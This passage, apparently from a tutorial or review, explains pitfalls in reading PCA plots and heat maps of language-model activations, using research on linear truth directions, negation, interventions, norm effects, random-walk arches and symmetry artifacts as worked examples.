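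The fixed plane may still miss how the new set differs. If PCA is fitted to only the four activations with +3 as their second entry, two components explain 100 per cent of the variance, which is all in the third and fourth entries. The four activations with −3 then land exactly on top of the first four in the plot, although the activations in each overlapping pair are 6 apart. The 100 per cent applies only to the set used for fitting, so the share of the new set's variance that lies in the plane needs a separate calculation. The distance between the two sets' averages also needs one, because the new set's variance is measured around its own average and doesn't reveal the offset of 6.

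After centring, *n* prompts can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions, so 50 prompts have at most 49 components with any variance, whatever the model's width. Jolliffe and Cadima cite research showing that when there are far fewer observations than dimensions, a sample's components can differ greatly from the population's. That research mostly assumes a few structured directions among many noisy ones, which may or may not describe activations. Refitting PCA on random halves of the prompts shows whether the plane is stable.

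### How many dimensions the activations fill

The participation ratio (PR), which determined the chance spread for centred cosines, also indicates how much of the variance a two-component plot can show. If *k* components have equal variance and the rest have none, the PR is exactly *k*. If the centred activations all have the same norm, the PR is also 1 divided by the mean squared cosine in the centred heat map, including the diagonal. A heat map whose off-diagonal cells are mostly pale therefore goes with a high PR and a scatter plot that leaves out most of the variance.

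Two components can hold at most √(2/PR) of the variance, where PR is the participation ratio. At a ratio of 50, a two-component plot can show at most 20 per cent of the variance. A low ratio doesn't guarantee that the plot shows a large share. If one component has half the variance and a thousand others divide the rest equally, the ratio is just under 4, but the first two components together hold barely more than half. The ratio also can't exceed *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of prompts, so a value near 49 computed from 50 prompts reflects the number of prompts more than the model.

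### t-SNE, UMAP and axes chosen from labels

Two popular alternatives to PCA, t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018), are designed to keep neighbouring points together. In outline, t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves points around the plane until the probabilities there match the original ones. UMAP builds a graph linking each point to its nearest neighbours, then tries to preserve that graph in the layout. De Bodt and colleagues say both are typically used to visualise clusters.

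Neither method's axes correspond to directions in activation space, so you can't calculate the variance each axis explains or use an axis as a direction in an intervention. Both methods can increase the distances between points as well as shrink them. Nguyen and Holmes warn that the arrangement of groups that aren't neighbours is uninformative, so in a t-SNE plot of three clusters, the two closest together need not be the most similar. The layout also depends on settings such as the number of neighbours. These methods can be worth trying on thousands of activations with many clusters. For 50 prompts and two labels, PCA is easier to interpret and to check against the heat map.

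PCA and both of these methods ignore the labels, whereas the difference between class averages in Northeastern's exercise is computed from them. If the fourth entry carries the label in the eight-vector example, this difference is (0, 0, 0, 1). Projecting onto it puts one class at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, which recovers the separation that the two-component plot lost. Linear discriminant analysis, which Nguyen and Holmes suggest for separating known categories, also accounts for the variation within each class.

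A plot on such an axis looks just like a PCA plot, so the caption has to state how the researcher chose the axis. The class averages are bound to differ along a mean-difference axis, even when the labels are random, and with thousands of dimensions and few prompts the classes may separate completely. The researcher therefore has to check whether the classes also separate on held-out prompts, which weren't used to compute the axis.

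## A case in full: true and false statements

Research on whether a language model represents the truth of a statement has gone from a first PCA plot through probes and interventions to several revisions of the answer. By 2023 researchers had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that one of these probes failed when a statement contained the word "not", so it might have learned something that usually accompanies truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to much simpler statements and began by plotting the model's activations for them.

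### Statements from templates, and where to read them

Most of the datasets were built from templates so that the statements in each one differed mainly in whether they were true. One dataset has about 1,500 statements placing cities in countries, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Others contain statements that give translations of Spanish words or compare two numbers. The city and translation datasets also have negated versions, made by inserting "not" into each statement.

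The templates also removed some confounds. Each false city statement got a random country, chosen in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. The number words ran only from fifty-one to ninety-nine, because with a wider range the first components mostly showed the size of the numbers.

To choose a position, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Their prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved every activation. Then they reran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one and measuring the log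 probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

Replacing activations had a large effect in three places. The effects at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the activations already decoded to words like "true", are unsurprising. The third place was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the activations there hold the statement's truth value.

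For the plots they dropped the examples and the question, which left the full stop as the last token. They had chosen that position in a setting where the model had to judge the statement, which it no longer had to do. The choice also doesn't carry over to every model and dataset. In LLaMA-2-70B the full stop mattered for city statements but not for translations.

### The first plots

The first two principal components separated true from false statements in the templated datasets at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. The same separation appeared in the 70B model. In the 13B model, it emerged quickly in the early middle layers, but somewhat later for statements joined by "and".

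When the activations came from the word before the full stop, the first components sometimes grouped statements by that word rather than by truth. True and false statements ending in "China", for example, fell in the same cluster.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect of ending statements with a full stop in six small models, using pairs of statements that differ in one word ("The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet"). The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is perfect separation with the sign reversed. At layer 0, before the model has computed anything, AUC is exactly 0.5 with the full stop because the last tokens are identical. Without the full stop, it averaged 0.534. Leaving out the full stop also cut the average advantage of a full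 probe over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016, so truth would have looked one-dimensional in nearly every model. Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the final word.

Marks and Tegmark then compared the direction of separation between datasets. The first component of the city statements also separated true from false in several other sets, including some that other researchers had collected without templates. But there were striking exceptions:

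- In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. In the 70B model they shared a direction, and in the 7B model the points clustered by surface details such as the word "eighty".
- In LLaMA-2-13B, city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction later.

With a single truth direction and nothing else correlated with truth, every dataset would have separated the same way.

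### Two features behind one label

Marks and Tegmark explain the exceptions with two features, f+ and f−. For the city statements, f+ could be truth and f− the closeness of the association between two names, as between Beijing and China. The explanation needs four premises:

1. The model represents both features linearly.
2. f+ goes with truth in the original statements and in the negations.
3. f− goes with truth in the original statements and against it in the negations. "Paris is not in France" is false, but the two names are still closely associated.
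4. PCA shows whichever feature varies more in the set.

To see what follows, suppose f+ and f− lie at right angles and contribute *a* and *b* to each centred activation:

| Statement | Label | f+ | f− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | *a* | *b* |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −*a* | −*b* |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | *a* | −*b* |
| Paris is not in France | False | −*a* | *b* |

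The original statements separate along (*a*, *b*) and the negations along (*a*, −*b*). The cosine between these directions is

$$\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

The cosine is −0.8 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so the two sets separate in nearly opposite directions. It is 0 when *a* = *b*, and 0.8 when *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B is what we would see if truth grew relative to association as the model processed the statement. The city statements alone could not have revealed the problem, because their points in the table all lie on the line through (*a*, *b*), and a plot looks the same whether that line mostly reflects truth or association.

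The third premise now has fairly direct support. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained a probe on simple city statements in two base models (models without chat training), OLMo 2 and Apertus, and applied it to negated statements. The probe separated true from false ones with the wrong sign, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations. The learned direction apparently encoded whether city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". Other probes recovered the truth of every negated statement from the same models, so the information was present but not along that direction.

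For the first premise, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a model would represent truth. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that represents a claim about a faked moon landing as false can therefore better predict that a claim about a flat Earth will follow. This is a hypothesis about training, and it doesn't show that a particular direction in a particular model represents truth.

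The second premise is harder to establish. When true and false statements separate along perpendicular directions in two datasets, the model might have one direction for the truth of plain statements and an unrelated one for the truth of negations, rather than a shared f+. The two descriptions are geometrically equivalent, because any two vectors can be written as the sum and difference of two others. Evidence for a shared f+ therefore has to come from other kinds of statement.

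### Probable text, transfer and interventions

Before that, text probability had to be ruled out as an explanation, because true statements are often more probable as text than false ones. Truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. In the negated sets the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

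Marks and Tegmark therefore made a control set of 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this set classified the translations accurately but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where the more probable statements tend to be false. Probability alone therefore can't explain a probe that works on both kinds of dataset.

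In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified over 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. Adding negated city statements to the training set also helped, mostly on negated translations. The f+ and f− account predicts this, because a probe can't rely on f− if it goes with truth in some training statements and with falsehood in others.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later tested how well a classifier could tell true statements from false ones using only their wording. Within most of the datasets it did no better than chance. On the two number sets its accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those sets, or a plot that separates their true and false statements, is weak evidence about the model. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number sets and tested it on translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the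 published probes reached 0.97. The probes' transfer to translations is therefore much stronger evidence about the model than separation within a dataset.

The interventions asked whether the directions affect what the model answers. Marks and Tegmark gave the model a Spanish translation to label as true or false, and shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a direction learned from another dataset. They scaled the effect so that 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels genuinely true ones (or the reverse). The directions in this table are differences between the class averages:

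| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, had much less effect in the 13B model (0.13 and 0.19 for the cities), although the two kinds of probe classified translations about equally well. Evidently, how accurately a direction separates true from false statements is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the model's answer.

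Two rows of the table do not fit the account well. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements made the direction much less effective, when it should have cancelled an f− and improved the direction. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this. The direction from probable text also worked surprisingly well, which they suggest is because truth and probability are almost interchangeable in the translations. If so, the translations were a poor choice for telling the two apart, and their negations would have been a better test.

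### Adding negations: a plane instead of a line

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the two features into a model they could fit. They used six topics, each with plain and negated statements, and approximated every activation as

$$\hat h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ corresponds to f+, and $t_P$, whose meaning reverses with negation, to f−.

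One pair of vectors worked for all six topics. A fit to a single topic would prove nothing, because the formula can fit any two directions of separation. Bürger and colleagues fitted the pair on five topics and tested it on the sixth, at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Along $t_G$, true and false statements separated with an AUC near 1, whether plain or negated. Along $t_P$, the AUC was near 1 for plain statements and near 0 for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements learns roughly $t_G + t_P$, which explains why earlier probes failed on statements with "not".

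Someone plotting the raw activations might well have missed this plane, because it captures only about 10 per cent of their variance. Bürger and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each dataset, and ran PCA on those averages. The first two components then explained over 60 per cent of the variance and matched $t_G$ and $t_P$ with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Some of that increase comes from the procedure, because the 24 averages from the twelve datasets form opposite pairs and so span at most twelve dimensions. The first two components would therefore explain at least a sixth of the variance whatever the data.

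Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no prominent third component. But after Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the activations, they could still separate true from false city statements, presumably by features specific to that topic. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

The need for two dimensions also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. By the formula for the cosine, the directions separating true from false in plain and in negated statements would have a cosine of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at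 layer 12, much as in Marks and Tegmark's plots of a different model. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on new plain statements and almost perfectly wrong on negated ones. A plot of only the plain statements at layer 7 would have shown true and false cleanly separated, without revealing this reversal.

Poulis and colleagues also found limits that negation doesn't explain. At layer 25, probes trained on simple facts didn't generalize to statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Asking the model whether a statement is correct, instead of presenting the statement alone, rotated the direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees in early and middle layers. A control with the same final token gave consistent results, so the last token didn't cause the rotation.

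Vicidomini found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to plain statements reached an AUC of 0.981 on plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones. When Vicidomini pooled the differences between true and false statements of both kinds, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with the general truth direction. So at a middle layer of this small model, the strongest pattern in the mixed set was a feature whose meaning reverses between plain and negated statements. A reader who labelled the first axis "truth" would get half the statements wrong.

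### Cones: counting directions by their effect

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, instead counted the directions that could change the model's answer. They had Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models judge simple statements with "Yes" or "No", then used gradient descent to search for sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions. Adding any of these directions to the activations had to turn the answer to a false statement into "Yes". Removing it had to turn the answer to a true statement into "No", and the model had to respond to unrelated prompts much as before. Combining the directions with weights of zero or more gives a cone, and Yu and colleagues tested 64 random directions within each cone.

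In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a direction from the cone switched every answer, whether the cone had one dimension or five. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of answers switched stayed above 97 per cent. The intervention worked less well in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, it switched 100 per cent of answers with two dimensions, but 53.7 per cent with three and 27.1 per cent with five.

These five dimensions are compatible with the two that Bürger and colleagues found. Their PCA found the directions along which average activations differ most, whereas the cone contains directions that affect the answer, even if activations hardly vary along them. It is also unclear whether the cone represents truth. Its three datasets contain only plain statements, so we can't use them to distinguish truth from association, and the true answer was always "Yes". The directions worked best at about 60 to 75 per cent of the model's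 depth, near the point where Haim and McNamee found that the last token starts to determine the answer. The cone may therefore contain several ways of making the model reply "Yes". Adding negated statements, and questions for which "No" affirms the truth, would help to settle this.

### Beyond templates

All the clear plots so far depend on statements that differ in little besides truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when statements differ in other ways too. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements honestly, to judge them with no mention of honesty, or to judge them incorrectly, and read the activations at the last token before the answer. For the city statements, PCA separated true from false under all three instructions. The groups began to split around layer 8 and stayed apart through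 layer 32.

Long and colleagues then plotted two collections of varied claims, CommonClaim and CounterFact. True and false statements overlapped at every layer, though probes trained on templated statements still predicted the model's answers on such claims better than chance. They explain the overlap by differences in wording and grammar, which they say dominate the first two components when sentences vary more. This is plausible, but the colouring may also contribute. Colours mark whether each claim is true, and the model judged only about 75 per cent of the claims correctly, so roughly a quarter of the points have a colour that disagrees with the model's answer. Recolouring the points by the model's answer would show how much of the overlap this mismatch accounts for.

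The choice of axes also affects whether true and false claims separate in the plot. Marks and Tegmark saw separation in varied claims, but they projected those claims onto components fitted to the city statements. Long and colleagues fitted components to each collection separately, so a real difference between true and false claims could be missing from their plots, like the fourth entry of the eight activations.

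The clusters in the plots under the three instructions may also reflect the model's answer, because Long and colleagues used the position where the model is about to write "True" or "False". For these simple statements, the answer nearly always matches the truth under the honest instruction and is usually the opposite under the deceptive one, so grouping the statements by truth or by answer would produce the same two groups.

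Vicidomini's study of fourteen models, with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, suggests that what a model knows also affects how its plots look. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction reached an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts and 0.792 on CounterFact, where the model could complete only 32 per cent of a sample of the facts. The CounterFact activations formed no distinct clusters. The distance between the class averages was only about half the spread of the points, so a scatter plot shows a gradual shift from one colour to the other. Mixing in statements from another dataset lowered the single direction's AUC to 0.638, while a full probe still reached 0.841.

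Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less, and reports that within each model family the gap between the single direction and the full probe shrinks as knowledge grows. But in the study's own figures, the Gemma model that knew slightly more had a gap of 0.098, against 0.007 for the other, and the more knowledgeable Granite model also had a slightly larger gap. It is safer to conclude that a single direction separates familiar facts better than obscure ones.

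### What the first plots got right

The separation in Marks and Tegmark's plots was real, and transfer between unrelated datasets later showed that the statements' wording couldn't explain it. The plots of opposite and perpendicular directions were even more useful, because they showed that something besides truth varied with the label. The 2024 two-dimensional model is largely the f+ and f− account with estimated vectors.

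The plots of plain statements could not show which feature they contained, truth or association. Inserting "not" into the statements did more to answer that question than any new way of plotting the activations, and it required no new method. The sets of varied claims then showed that the clean separation depended on the templates, and plots at every layer showed that a direction labeled "truth" at one layer could represent association at another.

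Most of these tests don't rule out the possibility that the plots separate statements by whether they are commonly believed, rather than by whether they are true. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so their plots can't show which it is. Adding negated statements doesn't help, because most people also believe that Paris is not in Japan. Separating the two explanations would require false statements that most people accept and true ones that most people reject, about subjects the model knows well.

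## What a two-component plot hides and what it can invent

In the collections of varied claims, true and false statements overlapped in the scatter plots, but probes still predicted the model's answers better than chance. PCA picks the directions with the most variance, whether or not the model uses them, so a plot can leave out something the model computes reliably. A plot can also show a neat shape in activations that contain nothing of interest.

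### Variance and importance

When two groups separate along PC1, the distinction between them is not necessarily the most important one for the model's task, even though PC1 has the most variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that receives a list of binary values and answers two separate yes-or-no questions about it. The answer to the easy question is a linear function of the inputs, and the answer to the hard one is highly nonlinear. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard answer only about 5 per cent. The first several components grouped the inputs by the easy answer and showed little trace of the hard one.

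Both answers are read out of that layer by the same kind of linear readout, and the weaker one works just as well because the readout can give it larger weights. If each answer shifts the activation by a fixed amount along its own direction, a tenfold difference in variance is only about a 3.2-fold difference in distance (the square root of 10), so weights 3.2 times as large can make up for it. PCA doesn't show this because it uses only the activations, while the output depends on the activations multiplied by the weights.

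A centred heat map has the same weakness. Suppose the activations have equal norms, and the other 45 per cent of the variance is unrelated between inputs. Two inputs that share both answers then have a cosine of about 0.55. If only the hard answer differs, the cosine is 0.45, and if only the easy answer differs, it is −0.45. The easy answer produces two obvious blocks, and the hard answer only slightly changes the shade within them. Lampinen and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave much the same bias as other measures.

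They trace the imbalance partly to the order of learning, since networks tend to learn simple features first and these end up with more of the variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A nonlinear feature can also take several forms that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features that are common in the training data also get a larger share of the variance. Most of the examples are small networks, although similar biases appear in transformers. Simple, frequent properties such as topic and format would probably dominate the first components in a language model, but these experiments don't measure that.

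Homomorphic encryption gives an extreme, hypothetical example of the separation between variance and importance. It is a way to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, where each step produces an encrypted number that decrypts to the correct result. A network that worked like this could reason systematically while its activations looked like noise to PCA, a heat map and a linear probe. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that real networks do this, and they note that it is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason networks use simpler formats. Still, the example shows that a model could be computing a property even if no plot shows it.

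Calling the imbalance a bias is arguably unfair, because it reflects real differences between the two computations. The easy feature is present and affects the output, and its size determines how much the activation must change to alter the network's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues accept most of this, but they object to treating what the analysis finds as everything there is.

Giving every direction equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. In the small network, all but two directions in the last layer must be irrelevant to the output, because there are only two answers to read out. A better check is to compute how much variance the label accounts for. With two classes of equal size, whose average activations are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the label's share is

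$$\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2/4}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

If the label explains 5 per cent of the variance and PC2 explains 10 per cent, the plot may well miss the label, and a probe tested on held-out prompts is a better way to look for it. Small percentages need careful interpretation because even random labels explain 1/(*n* − 1) of the variance on average, which is 2.6 per cent for 40 prompts.

### A first component that measures norm

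Sometimes PC1 shows only the length of the activation vectors. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) examined how Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, represents contradictions and paradoxes. The study used 85 prompts in 17 families, each containing a statement such as "This sentence is false", three rewordings, and a similar statement that makes ordinary sense. The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Lee saved the last-token activations just before the answer and fitted PCA separately at four layers.

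At layer 12, the first two components explained 94.3 per cent of the variance, but a plot of them would mostly show differences in the activations' norms. PC1 alone explained 92.2 per cent, and its scores correlated with the norms at 0.99995. When Lee scaled every activation to length 1 and ran PCA again, PC1's share fell to 26.1 per cent.

The first principal component (PC1) can mostly reflect differences in length when activations point in similar directions. If each activation is roughly $r_i u$, where $u$ is a shared direction and $r_i$ is the norm, centring leaves $(r_i-\bar r)u$. This removes the shared offset but keeps the differences in length, which all lie along one line. Suppose the norms average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and all other variation has a combined standard deviation of 5. PC1 then accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance (100/125), although the raw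 cosines are all close to 1.

The centred heat map has the same problem. After centring, the activations with above-average norms point along *u* and the others point along −*u*, so the map shows two blocks, one for long activations and one for short. Scaling the centred activations to length 1 makes the split sharper. Scaling removes the effect of norm only if it is done before centring.

A correlation as high as Lee's could also come from a single coordinate so large that it accounts for almost the whole norm, like the one that averaged 180 in XLNet's final layer. In that case one entry of PC1 is close to 1 or −1, which distinguishes the two explanations. Norm may also be related to the label, so it is worth comparing the classes' norms before discarding the norm.

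Lee's plots showed no clean clusters for the four labels at any of the four layers. Yet a linear probe trained to separate coherent statements from the rest reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so chance is 0.5. Lee always tested the probe on families left out of its training. Prompt length alone gave 0.54, and classifiers that used only the wording gave at most 0.52. At layer 12, where the first two components explained the most variance, the probe reached only 0.69.

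The probe may have learned something about how Lee wrote the controls rather than coherence itself, because the controls and the coherent statements were the same 17 statements. The wording classifiers make this less likely, but they use only short runs of words and characters. The model itself correctly classified only 7 of the 17 coherent statements, and it labelled 58 of the 85 prompts as paradoxes. The probe's peak is also the best result from 35 depths, although it remained significant after Lee corrected for that (p = 0.018). The two-component plots therefore probably missed a real difference between the two groups of prompts, but that difference may not be coherence.

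### How much variance noise puts on PC1

Whether 26 per cent is a lot depends on what a set without any structure would give. For *n* random vectors whose variance is spread evenly over *D* dimensions, a standard result from random matrix theory puts PC1's share at about

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{D}}\right)^2$$

With 40 random vectors of width 2,560, the formula gives PC1 about 3 per cent of the variance. An equal division among 39 components would give each 2.6 per cent. PC1 gets more because the variances differ by chance and PCA sorts them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) also point out this effect in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Even pure noise therefore produces a declining series of explained variances. For Lee's 85 prompts, the formula gives 1.7 per cent, so 26.1 per cent is far more than this kind of noise would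 produce.

It isn't a demanding standard, though. Several other uninformative sets of 40 vectors do much better:

| Set of 40 vectors | PC1's share | What the plot looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random, width 2,560 | 3% | A round cloud |
| Random, but confined to 200 dimensions | 5% | A round cloud |
| Random, except that one vector is ten times as long | 72% | A distant point and a tight clump |
| Each vector is the previous one plus a random step | 61% | An arch |

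The second row matters because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A better baseline for a real set is to shuffle each coordinate's values among the prompts, independently of the other coordinates, and run PCA again. This preserves each coordinate's variance and destroys any relationship between coordinates. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range of variance shares to compare with the real one. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* (2026), a paper on simulated neurons, reports a similar test, with 10,000 permutations and a p-value for each component's explained variance.

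If a single huge coordinate produces PC1, the shuffled sets have an equally large PC1, so this baseline also detects that problem. But it depends on the choice of axes and would miss the same variance spread along a diagonal. The methods for choosing the number of components listed by SOCR, a teaching resource at the University of Michigan, include parallel analysis, which makes this kind of comparison with random data, and the broken-stick rule, which compares the components' shares of the variance with the pieces of a stick broken at random. With 39 pieces, the longest averages 11 per cent of the stick, so this rule is stricter than the 3 per cent baseline.

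A component that exceeds these baselines is unlikely to be independent noise. The arch in the last row of the table exceeds all of them.

### Arcs and waves

Many sets of prompts have a natural order. A researcher might put each number from 1 to 40 in turn into the same sentence, or cut off a story after each of its first 40 sentences. Activations for neighbouring prompts tend to be similar. The simplest model of such a set is a random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus a random step. In thousands of dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the walk keeps moving away from its starting point and doesn't tend to bend in any particular direction.

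Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA does to a long walk of this kind. Component *k* has a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which gives 61 per cent for PC1 and 15 per cent for PC2. The score of step *t* out of *n* on component *k* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

So PC1 runs steadily from one end of the walk to the other, and PC2 goes down and comes back up. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta-1$, the PC2 score is a quadratic function of the PC1 score. If *A* is the largest PC1 score, then

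$$z_2=\frac{z_1^2}{A}-\frac{A}{2}$$

Plotting the first two principal components of a high-dimensional random walk gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves very closely. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as they average zero and vary in many more dimensions than there are steps. If the steps have a consistent drift, PC1 follows the drift and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift.

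The two ends of the arch have similar PC2 scores, which can lead a reader to look for something they share. For the prompts with numbers from 1 to 40, the two ends are further apart than any other pair in the set, but PC2 would separate the middle numbers from both the smallest and the largest. A reader could therefore mistake PC2 for a direction for "extreme values".

Random walks are only one source of these curves. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which prompted Dyer and Kording's commentary, found oscillating components in signals that are merely smooth or slightly shifted in time. People have mistaken such waves for findings. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* cites a 1994 book on human genetics that reported periodic effects after applying PCA to genetic data.

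The sine and cosine waves can appear in the entries of the components or in the scores. Konstantin (2012), also in a blog post, made 1,000 copies of one random vector, shifted each by a random amount, ran PCA and found the waves in the components. Waves there can't mislead anyone about activations, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaningful order. The waves to watch for are in the scores, which follow the order of the prompts.

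The two components can also follow the order of the layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so if the updates at successive layers were unrelated and similar in size, one token's activations across 32 layers would form a random walk, which would appear as an arch in the plot. Real updates grow with depth, which would distort the curve, but the fact that each layer adds to the previous one is still enough to explain a smooth path from the first layer to the last.

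To check an arc, one can plot the scores on PC1 to PC4 against the order of the prompts. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) write that in phantom oscillations each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. They needed to rule this out because, in small networks they had trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, the vectors for successive proton numbers formed a helix on the first three components. The vectors also separated into even and odd numbers, which smoothness can't explain because it would keep each number close to its neighbours.

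Their other check was to keep only the first few components of the activations, set the rest to zero, and let the network continue. The network kept most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that those components matter to the network's output, but weaker evidence that the spiral is meaningful, because if similar nuclei have similar energies, a smooth curve with no further meaning could also preserve most of the accuracy.

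*The purposeful drunkard*, another blog post, recommends a random walk as a null hypothesis for ordered data in which each item depends on the one before. One way to build such a walk from real activations is to take the differences between neighbours, flip the sign of each at random, and take their running sum. If the new plots have the same arch as the original, the arch needs no explanation beyond the gradual change from one prompt to the next. Shuffling the prompts can't test this, because PCA ignores their order and would return the same plot.

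### Patterns that come from the symmetry of the prompts

Some prompt sets are cyclic, such as one prompt for each month of the year. Suppose the activations for the months have norm 1, with a cosine of 0.4 between neighbouring months and 0 between all others. In activation space, January is then equally far from March and July, at a distance of 1.41. But the first two components place the months on a perfect circle, where January is 0.53 from March and 1.06 from July.

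The circle is unavoidable because the table of dot products depends only on how many months separate each pair, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for physical systems that look the same from every site on a grid. In the example, the two components explain only 33 per cent of the variance, which is one clue that something is missing. The centred heat map is a better clue, with a cosine of 0.29 between neighbours and −0.18 between all other pairs. If the activations lay on a circle, the cosines would fall steadily from 0.87 for neighbours to −1 for opposite months. A circular plot of days or months may reflect a circle in the model, but it could also result from similarity between neighbours alone.

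Symmetry can also make equivalent representations look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four artificial neurons that encode a position on a ring. Each neuron responds to half of the ring, and the four are evenly spaced. If all four are rotated by the same angle $\varphi$, a linear readout can still recover every position exactly. But the cosine between two positions a quarter-turn apart is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, for angles up to 90 degrees. At 0 degrees the cosine is 0, and a heat map of four evenly spaced positions is blank apart from its diagonal. At 45 degrees it is 0.5, and each position in the heat map resembles its two neighbours.

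The scatter plot changes too. At 0 degrees, PCA finds three components with equal variance, so the choice of the first two is arbitrary. At 45 degrees, the four positions form a square, so the first two components capture all the variance. Someone comparing the two networks might conclude that only one represents the ring, even though both hold the same information.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found the effect in networks trained on images, but whether it occurs in language models is an open question. The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat every position alike, and months aren't interchangeable in text, since December and January have distinct associations. The effect is still a reason not to compare two models, or two layers, by the appearance of their plots. It is safer to compare how accurately a probe recovers the property from each. Adding prompts between the original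 ones, such as mid-month dates, also helps show how much of a pattern depends on the few positions the researcher chose.

### One unusual prompt

In the table of uninformative sets, one long vector among 40 raised PC1's share of the variance from 3 to 72 per cent. Dyer and Kording list local outliers among the common features of data that make PCA results hard to interpret. An outlier among last-token activations often comes from an extraction mistake, such as a missing start token or a vector saved from the first position. PC1 then mostly measures distance to the outlier, and the other 39 points crowd together so closely that the plot hides any pattern among them.

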